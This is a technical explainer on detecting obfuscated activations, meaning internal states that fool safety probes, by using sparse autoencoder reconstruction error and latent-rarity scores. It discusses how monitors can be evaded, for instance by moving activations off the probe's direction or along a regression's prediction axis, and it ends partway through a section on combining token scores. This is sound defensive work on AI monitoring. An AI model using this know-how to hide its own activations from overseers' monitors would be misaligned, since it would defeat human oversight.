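# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as a signal of off-distribution or obfuscated activations

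## Activations, monitors and the case for watching reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a larger network's internal states by adding together a few patterns from a large learned set. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original state and the reconstructed one. Researchers developed SAEs to interpret language models, and for that purpose the error is mostly a nuisance, since it reflects what the interpretation leaves out. The error may also help detect attacks. Some AI developers monitor a model's internal states to catch misuse, and an attacker can respond by searching for inputs that make those states look harmless. If such inputs produce states that rarely occur on ordinary text, an SAE trained on ordinary text might reconstruct them poorly, and the size of the error might reveal the attack.

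### Activations and the monitors that read them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The model uses the vector from the last layer to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. Many vision models process patches of an image in the same way.

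A monitor is a detector that reads activations and flags a behaviour or topic of concern. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which takes the dot product of the activation $x$ and a fixed weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and raises an alarm if the score $w \cdot x + b$ passes a threshold. Developers find $w$ by training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless conversations. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to find out what information a frozen network holds at each layer, and only later did probes become safety monitors (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their main attraction is that they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) use a small recurrent network instead of the linear formula. They score every token while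 the model is writing and can flag harm in the middle of an answer.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, call an activation obfuscated when a monitor gives it a low score even though the concept it should detect is clearly present. The definition is relative to a particular monitor, since one monitor may miss an activation that another catches. The model must also still produce the behaviour, so an input that lowers the monitor's score by making the model produce gibberish does not count.

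Obfuscation might be possible because a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation measures position along one direction and ignores the other 4,095. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on the network, and Bailey and colleagues describe two possibilities. If only activations with a large component along a single "harmfulness direction" can produce harmful output, a probe aligned with that direction is safe. If many separate regions of activation space support the same output, a monitor trained on examples from some of them may miss the rest. Obfuscation could also arise without an outside attacker, since training that penalizes a model whenever a monitor fires could push the model towards activations that the monitor does not recognize.

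### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

SAEs rest on the assumption that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) writes this as $x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the available directions, $\alpha$ gives their weights and is mostly zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder that is small in expectation. This expectation is an average over the activations that the network produces on some body of text, so the remainder can still be large for a single activation, and the assumption doesn't constrain it for activations from elsewhere.

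An SAE computes its version of $\alpha$ in one step, with an encoder, and then rebuilds the activation with a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The activation $x$ has $n$ entries and the code $f(x)$ has $m$, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Each entry of the code is a latent, and its value is the latent's strength. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one direction per latent, form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, and the number of nonzero latents is the L0. In a good dictionary, many latents correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a legal register. The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, or its squared length $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ when a single number is more convenient.

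Training adjusts the weights to make the error small while keeping the code sparse. There are three common ways of doing the latter. The oldest of them adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where $\|f(x)\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' strengths and $\alpha$ is now a single number chosen by the developer. In this version $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The L1 penalty also has a side effect, in that it rewards the SAE for understating the strength of latents that really are present.

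The TopK method drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ strongest latents for each activation. It comes from Makhzani and Frey's work on k-sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adopted it for language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* because it controls sparsity directly. The JumpReLU method gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU in the Gemma Scope SAEs it published for its Gemma 2 models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies these SAEs.

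The sparsity method affects how an abnormal activation can show up. Under L1 or JumpReLU, it may switch on many more latents than usual, or many fewer. Under TopK, at most $K$ latents can be active, so any sign of abnormality has to appear in the reconstruction error or in which latents are active.

Sparsity also makes the error informative. Without a sparsity constraint, a ReLU SAE with $2n$ latents could assign two to each of an activation's $n$ coordinates, one recording the coordinate's size when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Subtracting the second from the first returns the coordinate, so this SAE would reconstruct every possible activation perfectly, and its error couldn't distinguish abnormal activations from normal ones. An SAE that can use only a few latents at a time can't reconstruct every activation well, and training makes it better at reconstructing the common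 ones.

As a toy case, suppose that activations had three coordinates and that ordinary text never moved the third away from zero. Dictionary directions outside the plane of the first two would then not help reduce the SAE's training loss. If the SAE's dictionary and bias lay in that plane, its best possible reconstruction of the activation (3, 1, 2) would be (3, 1, 0), with a squared error of 4. But an unusual combination of the first two coordinates would still lie in the plane, so it might not increase the error at all.

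### From sparse coding to anomaly detection

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the use of reconstruction error as a signal have separate histories. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) places SAEs in a line of work on sparse dictionary learning that includes Olshausen and Field's 1996 papers, which described small patches of natural images as sums of a few learned elements. Researchers in that tradition aim to find good elements, and the error is just what is left over.

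*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes anomaly detection as defining what is normal and then flagging whatever deviates from it. An autoencoder suits this task because its training needs no examples of the abnormal. One trains it on normal data, measures how badly it reconstructs each new case, and treats a large error as a warning. Later papers commonly cite Sakurada and Yairi (2014) for this method. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) applied a sparse version to traffic between internet-connected devices, on the reasoning that the error is larger for data that differ from the training data.

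Researchers have since applied the same method to the internal states of AI models. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an ordinary autoencoder with a three-layer encoder to reconstruct internal representations of safe inputs only. It treats high error at test time as evidence of a jailbreak, an input designed to get around a model's safety training. This approach is appealing because the defender doesn't need to have seen the attack before.

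An SAE built for interpretability differs from this detector in its training data. Developers typically train it on activations from a very broad sample of text, which will include crime fiction, chemistry, malware write-ups and a fair amount of abuse. For such an SAE, "off-distribution" means improbable among those activations, not harmful. A polite letter in a language missing from the sample may be further off-distribution than a threat in plain English.

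In 2024, alignment researchers in online forums raised an objection to using SAEs for anomaly detection. An SAE learns latents only for what occurred in its training data. If an anomaly was absent from that data, no latent represents it, so nobody can check whether a "model is being subverted" latent is active. One reply argued that the missing latent should make the SAE reconstruct the activation unusually badly, so reconstruction error might reveal anomalies that the latents don't represent.

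That reply raised the question of why the autoencoder should be sparse. If only the error matters, an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer also discards whatever it did not learn to represent, and it may be easier to train. Sparsity could help in two ways. A defender could train the SAE on all available data, including untrusted data that might contain anomalies, and then use trusted data to establish which latents are normal. Or the defender could look for familiar latents in unfamiliar combinations, which may be easier to spot in a sparse code than in the raw activation. Both approaches use the latents as well as the error, which is why current versions of the proposal usually do too. A developer who has already trained an SAE for interpretability can also compute the error with almost no extra work.

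### The proposal as a chain of claims

Put together, the case for using an SAE to catch obfuscated activations comes down to three claims:

1. An activation that evades a monitor while still supporting the monitored behaviour has moved off-distribution.
2. The SAE rebuilds off-distribution activations badly, or rebuilds them with unusual latents.
3. The resulting change is large enough to stand out from the variation among ordinary activations.

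The alarm catches an evasive activation only if the activation is off-distribution, this disturbs the reconstruction, and the disturbance is large enough to notice. If each condition held in 80% of the cases that met the previous ones, which is fairly generous, the alarm would still catch only about half of the attacks.

The argument that evasion leads off-distribution starts from the fact that a monitor learns how a network usually represents, say, instructions for a burglary. To produce the instructions without that representation, the network has to use some other method, and other methods are presumably rare, or they would have appeared in the monitor's training data. Bailey and colleagues sketch a similar idea, in which activations optimized against a probe end up far from the benign ones, where an anomaly detector can flag them. They call this geometry speculative. In the second half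 of their sketch, the attacker optimizes against the anomaly detector too, and the activations stay close to the benign ones. Their experiments with both kinds of detector are the main evidence on whether evasion leads off-distribution. The experiments used SAEs as a source of latents for detecting a chosen topic, so they do not directly test reconstruction error as an alarm. Participants in the forum discussions also raised the more general doubt that behaviour unusual for a model need not involve activations that are unusual for it.

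The most direct evidence on whether SAEs handle unfamiliar activations badly comes from inputs that are unusual but not adversarial. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) compares training text with text containing typos at rates of 20% and 80%, using an "energy" score that combines reconstruction error with the activity of spurious latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies vision models and uses only the latents. Such results can show that an SAE responds to novelty, but they provide less evidence about cases where an adversary has some choice over which novelty to introduce.

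Whether an attack's effect on reconstruction error stands out depends partly on how much the error varies on normal text, which a defender can measure without any examples of attacks. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* is the most relevant paper here because it studies the error that SAEs leave on ordinary activations. If that error already varies widely from token to token, a defender can detect an attack only when it raises the error by a very large amount.

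### Measuring whether an alarm stands out

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that score above the threshold, and the recall, or true positive rate, is the share of anomalous cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

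AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable in practice. Suppose every attack scores higher than 90% of normal inputs, while the other 10% of normal inputs (perhaps long tables or rare languages) score higher than every attack. The AUROC is 0.9. But if the operator tolerates a false positive rate of only 1%, the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches no attacks. Bailey and colleagues report recall at a 1% false positive rate, on the grounds that a chatbot should not refuse harmless requests too often.

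Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high, depending on whether the detector scores whole conversations or individual tokens. If it scores each conversation once, it will flag about one in a hundred harmless conversations. If it scores each token separately at the same rate, it will raise about five false alarms in a harmless 500-token answer.

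## What the reconstruction error is made of

SAEs leave a sizeable reconstruction error even on ordinary text, and an attack has to stand out above it. Researchers usually report this error as the unexplained fraction, which is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, with both averaged over many tokens. Some subtract the average activation before measuring the length, which makes the fraction larger. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports about 6% unexplained for an SAE with 16,896 latents trained on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 16% for an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

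Larger models tend to come with larger figures. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may have left as much as a third. For layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the survey quotes a fitted curve for the unexplained fraction of an SAE with $m$ latents:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

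The curve gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs anyone has measured, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved it irreducible.

### Features missing from the dictionary

The simplest source of error is a direction missing from the dictionary, as in the earlier toy case with three coordinates. If the dictionary consists of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the best reconstruction of the activation (2, 0, 1) is (2, 0, 0). The error is (0, 0, 1), with a squared length of 1. The activation's squared length is 4 + 1 = 5, so the unexplained fraction is 1/5 = 0.2. A better encoder wouldn't reduce this error, because every combination of the two dictionary directions has zero in the third coordinate.

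SAE dictionaries mostly lack rare features. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and it reduces its training loss most by using them for features that occur often. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. The SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions closely, and almost all of these were among the most frequent.

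The sparsity penalty also affects which features the dictionary leaves out. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out what an ideal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty would look like. A feature can stay out of such a dictionary if it varies widely even when any given latent is off. But suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador". Labradors appear only when dogs do, so the optimal "dog" latent has to absorb some of the "labrador" direction, and the feature can't remain entirely in the error. A stronger penalty lets more features stay out. With the L1 loss given earlier, in which $\alpha$ is the weight on the penalty, extra latents stop helping once every error vector is shorter than $\alpha/2$. So even a perfectly trained dictionary of unlimited size would leave some error under this penalty, though the theory doesn't cover TopK.

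Dorrell also tested the conditions on a real SAE for GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on web text like the SAE's training data, and none on English Wikipedia. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In code, the clearest signs of missing structure came from latents that responded to whitespace there but to formatting or low-level character information in the training text. A dictionary trained on code could usefully have represented indentation. These results support the idea that unfamiliar material affects the reconstruction error, but the unfamiliar material here was ordinary code and encyclopedia text in French and German.

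### What a linear map can predict

In the three-coordinate example, the error vector is always $(0, 0, x_3)$, where $x_3$ is the activation's third coordinate. This is a linear function of the activation, so someone who didn't know which direction was missing could still predict the error perfectly by fitting a linear regression to many activations and their errors.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran this regression in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their text was 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

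Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the squared length of each SAE's error from the dot product of the activation with a single weight vector. This predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance across the widths, sparsity levels, layers and models they tested, although it worked less well in the first and last few layers. In the toy example, the squared error is $x_3^2$, which isn't generally a linear function of $x_3$. But if the missing feature is either absent or present at some fixed strength $s$, then $x_3^2$ always equals $s\,x_3$, and a linear prediction is exact. Engels and colleagues argue that something similar happens in real models, where the error contains many sparse features pointing in nearly perpendicular directions.

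For the 131,000-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's norm, and the model's loss on the token were all much worse predictors of the size of the error than the whole activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. So in most of the network, how hard a token is to reconstruct depends on its context as well as on which token it is.

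The error vector itself was harder to predict. A linear map from the activation to the error captured between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and the share fell as SAEs got wider or used more latents. Engels and colleagues summarize this as about half. Shi and colleagues caution that the figure is an average over coordinates whose variances differ, so it isn't quite the share of the total error that the map explains. They also point out that a predictable error may not consist of features a person could interpret.

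The regression did more than undo shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, and if they had been otherwise accurate, the error would have been 10% of the activation and trivial to predict. The predicted error would then have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

A bigger dictionary reduces the linearly predictable part of the error, as expected if that part consists largely of features not yet learned. Narrower training data has a similar effect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained on clinical text and compared them with Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error with less linear structure. A defender who monitors a single kind of traffic could therefore start from a lower baseline, but text from outside that domain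 would presumably look more anomalous, whether or not it was an attack.

### What a linear map cannot predict

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for what is left of the activation after subtracting the SAE's reconstruction and the regression's prediction. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. It also stayed roughly constant for individual tokens in a sample of 100. If the trend continues, a larger dictionary won't reduce the SAE's error below this level.

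They explain this with a model in which the activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. If the SAE has learned the first $m$ features, the error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

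The sum covers the missing features, and the last term covers mistakes in the features the SAE learned, such as a strength that is too low or a direction that is slightly off.

An error introduced by the autoencoder can easily be nonlinear. If the second latent in the toy dictionary has a threshold of 0.5, the activation (2, 0.4, 0) leaves that latent off, and the error is 0.4 in the second coordinate. The activation (2, 0.6, 0) turns the latent on, and the error is zero. The error therefore grows with the coordinate up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no linear function does.

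Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces, while the linear part contains the missing features and most of the dense part. To check, they ran an SAE's reconstructions back through it as if they were activations, which let them add known amounts of each kind of noise. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense noise and 0.90 for introduced noise. However, the method didn't work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it seems to rely on some structure in SAE directions, and I would not put much weight on the exact proportions.

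Some independent evidence suggests that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, though not dramatically. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the network each explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at a given layer, so some of the error that looks irreducible at that layer can be predicted from elsewhere in the model.

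Earlier work also gives some support for the dense part. Gao and colleagues found that error approached a constant as dictionaries grew, and suggested that activations contain an unstructured component. Shi and colleagues describe the control experiment behind this suggestion. A larger dictionary barely helped on Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure to learn. The error fell roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. If real activations contain a similar component, an SAE will reconstruct it badly on all text.

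### Better codes that the encoder doesn't find

The encoder computes each code in a single step, so it may miss a better code that the dictionary allows. Researchers call the difference between the two the amortisation gap, because the SAE trains one encoder to find codes for all activations instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each one.

The gap can arise when dictionary directions overlap. Suppose two directions are $a$ = (1, 0, 0) and $c$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 0). The right code is 2 for $a$ and 0 for $c$. If the encoder measures each latent's strength by taking a dot product with its direction, it gets 2 for $a$ but also 1.6 for $c$, and the reconstruction overshoots to (3.28, 0.96, 0). An iterative method would first subtract $2a$, which leaves a remainder of zero, so $c$ would stay off. With only two latents, training could find encoder weights that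 avoid the problem. But a real SAE has far more latents than coordinates, and then no choice of weights works for every combination of latents.

O'Neill and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that every activation is a sum of a few known directions and that a good enough algorithm could recover the code. Even then, an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every code. The linear layer computes its scores from the activation's $n$ coordinates, so the scores all lie on an $n$-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of codes. The correct codes don't fit on such a surface, and applying the same simple function to each score separately doesn't change that. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly cites earlier work in which learning a good map from activations to codes required a specialized recurrent network, even with the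 dictionary known. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

The theorem is about finding the right latents, but an encoder can pick the wrong ones and still reconstruct the activation fairly well. A better encoder seems to reduce reconstruction error only slightly. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the usual encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer, and the unexplained fraction fell from 6.1% to 5.5%, with slightly fewer active latents. Each encoder had its own dictionary, so the change in dictionary may account for some of the drop. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem on Gemma 2 9B by freezing the dictionaries. They then used an algorithm called gradient pursuit to search for a better code for each activation,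 with the same number of latents as before. This reduced the unexplained fraction by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

Both tests used ordinary text, and the gap could be larger on unusual activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this using artificial data with known features. They withheld certain combinations of features from training, then tested the SAEs on those combinations. The SAEs recovered the features poorly. Running an iterative algorithm on the SAE's own dictionary barely helped, whereas the same algorithm with the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong, and that the encoder is a lesser one.

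Encoder error might help detection. If an attack combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, a crude encoder could reconstruct the result badly where a better encoder would reconstruct it well, so improving the encoder would remove part of the signal. This is speculative, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the SAE recovered the features, not how much the reconstruction error rose.

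### Whether the model uses what the SAE leaves out

A defender could treat the reconstruction error as harmless background noise if it had no effect on the model's predictions. One can test this by replacing an activation with its reconstruction during the model's computation and seeing how much the next-token predictions change. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

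In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (posting as wesg, 2024) replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their SAE reconstructions on 2 million tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, since shortening the activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect. The gap also persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it didn't depend on errors accumulating across the passage. For SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

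This looked like a serious problem because it suggested that SAEs were systematically losing the information the model relied on most. Gurnee listed a more mundane possibility. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model mostly ignores the directions in which activations vary little, then much of a random change has little effect on the model's output, and comparing the SAE error with it makes the error look worse than it should.

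Follow-up work mostly supports this. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to purely random directions than to random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But their comparison was flawed because moving from the original activation towards another one also subtracted part of the original, which has a strong effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, fixed this by using the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with a realistic covariance. Against this baseline, the effect of SAE errors was no longer unusually large. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same, though results still varied considerably between layers for reasons they could not explain.

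So SAE errors disturb the model about as much as realistic activation changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues got a compatible result on Gemma 2 9B when they added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction. Each part reversed some of the increase in the model's loss, roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict. Both parts therefore affect the model's predictions, and some of the information that supports a harmful behaviour could be in the error without making it larger than it often is on ordinary text.

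### What a raw error alarm would respond to

Much of the variation in error between ordinary tokens comes from the context. The clearest evidence is from Engels and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant. The predictions were accurate, although less so when the sizes were far apart. The larger SAEs had smaller errors overall, but their errors were highest on mostly the same tokens. A larger dictionary therefore lowers the error on ordinary tokens without making it much more even, and the dictionaries in an ensemble may reconstruct many of the same tokens poorly.

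Suppose a routine sentence typically gives a squared error of 100, and a difficult one, perhaps from a dense legal table, gives 400. An operator who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold above 400. An attack that doubles the routine sentence's error to 200 then goes undetected, because 200 is normal for the traffic as a whole, even though it is very unusual for that sentence. A harmless table that is slightly harder than usual still triggers a false alarm.

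Dividing the error by the squared length of the activation doesn't necessarily solve this, and it can make the results harder to interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that giving an ordinary SAE the average of all the activations in a conversational turn raised the unexplained fraction from 16% to 36%. The researchers take this as a sign that averages are well off-distribution for an SAE trained on single tokens, which seems right. But averaging also shortens activations, because differences between tokens partly cancel. If the squared length fell by more than about 54%, the raw squared error would have fallen. The averages could then look abnormal by the unexplained fraction but unusually easy to reconstruct by the raw error.

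A score that subtracts the predictable part of the error's size could detect smaller changes. If a linear function of the activation predicts 90% of the variance in the error's size, the remainder has a standard deviation about a third as large as the original.

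## Turning error and latent statistics into an alarm

An SAE-based detector encodes and decodes each token's activation $x$, producing a code $f(x)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. It uses one or both to compute an anomaly score for the token, combines the token scores into a prompt score, and raises an alarm if the prompt score exceeds a threshold.

### Scores based on the error

The simplest score is the squared error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. It rises when an activation gains a component that the dictionary can't express or that the encoder handles badly. It doesn't depend on which latents produced the reconstruction, so a bizarre combination of familiar features can get a normal score. It also varies with the scale of the activations, which differs between layers.

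The unexplained fraction corrects for scale. For one token it is

$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x - \mu\|_2^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. *FineScope* (2025) uses a version of this to train SAEs at several layers, with both sums taken over a batch of tokens, because it makes errors comparable across layers. On a single token, however, an attack can change the denominator too. Suppose a token has a squared error of 20 and a squared distance of 100 from the average, so the fraction is 20%. An attack raises the error to 30, but it also adds a large component that the dictionary reconstructs well, which takes the squared distance to 200. The fraction falls to 15% even though the error has grown by half. A fixed denominator, such as the average over clean text, avoids this problem. Within one layer it only changes the units, but it lets a defender add up errors from several layers.

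A third option is to subtract the error that one would expect for this activation:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 - (a \cdot x + b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ come from a linear regression on clean tokens, like the one in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. The routine sentence had an error of 100 and the legal table had 400. If the regression predicts 110 for the sentence and 390 for the table, the table's score is only 10. An attack that doubles the sentence's error to 200 without changing the prediction scores 90, so it now stands out. The benefit would generally be smaller for wider and sparser SAEs, whose errors were harder to predict.

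This score is vulnerable because its prediction depends on the same activation that the attacker is manipulating. If the attack moves $x$ in the direction of $a$, the predicted error rises along with the actual error. A prediction of 190 would leave the attacked sentence with a score of 10, the same as the table. The regression may also extrapolate badly to activations unlike those it was fitted on. This could happen even with ordinary short prompts, because Engels and colleagues left out roughly the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. A defender monitoring a chatbot would need to fit the regression on early tokens as well, and perhaps include token position as an input.

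### Scores based on the latents

L0, the number of active latents, is the simplest statistic of the code. In an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, an unfamiliar activation may switch on extra latents and raise L0. But if an attack replaces ten common latents with ten very rare ones, L0 stays the same.

A TopK SAE always keeps $K$ latents, so L0 is the same for every input and L0's AUROC is 0.5. This is why *At the Edge of Understanding*, whose energy score relies on latent activity, uses only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

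Other counts can still vary in a TopK SAE. If $K$ is 64, a prompt of 100 tokens could activate from 64 to 6,400 distinct latents, depending on how many latents the tokens share. SAEgis, the image-attack detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), counts only the active latents in a chosen group.

A more informative score gives rare latents more weight, and the idea of description length supplies the weights. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits a code for every activation and, once, the decoder that turns codes back into activations. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Over a large dataset the decoder's share becomes negligible, so what matters is the number of bits per code. A simple scheme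 uses $\log_2 m$ bits to say which of the $m$ latents is active and $B$ bits for its strength, so the total is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although the SAE's version loses some information.

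In this scheme every latent takes the same number of bits to send, so the total gives a defender no information beyond L0. If the sender and receiver know how often each latent fires, they can use a more efficient code with shorter messages for more common events, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. In an efficient code, an event with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore takes 1 bit when it fires, while one that fires on 1 token in 1,024 takes 10 bits.

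A latent that stays off has a cost too, $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is close to zero for most latents. Adding up the costs of all the latents, and subtracting what it would cost if every latent were off, gives the score

$$R(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,f_i(x) > 0} \log_2 \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of clean tokens on which latent $i$ fires. Suppose a normal token activates 50 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens. Each contributes 6.6 bits, for a total of about 331. If an attack replaces five of them with latents that fire on 1 token in 100,000, the total rises to about 381, while L0 is still 50. Unlike L0, this score also works with a TopK SAE. It leaves out the latents' strengths, whereas the energy score multiplies similar weights by them.

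Estimating $p_i$ is difficult for the latents that matter most. A latent that never fired in the clean sample would have a rate of zero and an infinite weight, so the defender has to assign it a small positive rate, and this choice can greatly affect the score.

Adding the bits also assumes that latents fire independently. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird" latents, where the bird latent should need fewer bits once the animal latent is known to be active. The simple sum counts both in full, so it overestimates the bits for the pair. For latents that never fire together, the sum is too low. If a Finnish latent and a chemistry latent each fire on 1% of tokens, the sum for the pair is about 13 bits, even if no clean token has ever activated both. An attack that combines common latents in a new way may therefore look ordinary.

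To detect unfamiliar combinations, one can compare the whole code with a typical one. A common measure is the cosine distance

$$1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot \bar{f}}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|\bar{f}\|_2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the mean code of some reference group. It is zero when the active latents have the same relative strengths as in the mean code, and multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change it.

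The choice of reference group matters a lot. Imagine an SAE with two latents, where half of clean tokens have the code (1, 0), the other half have (0, 1), and none have both latents active. The mean code is (0.5, 0.5). Both normal codes are at a cosine distance of 0.29 from this mean, while the abnormal code (1, 1) is at a distance of zero and so looks perfectly typical. If each group has its own mean, the normal codes are at a distance of zero from their nearest mean and the abnormal code is at 0.29. Image classifiers already sort inputs into classes, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares each image with the mean code of its predicted class. A general-purpose chatbot has no such classes, so a defender would have to create groups, perhaps by clustering clean codes.

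*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, where a model should only answer questions within one domain. This restriction makes it much easier to define what is typical. At each layer, the method combines the SAE codes of a prompt's tokens and records the strongest latents as a binary vector. It then examines how these vectors change across layers.

### Combining token scores

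Most of these scores apply to single tokens, while an operator usually has to decide about whole prompts. The two obvious ways of combining scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are to take their mean or their maximum. A compromise is to average over each run of $w$ consecutive tokens and take the highest average:

$$\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

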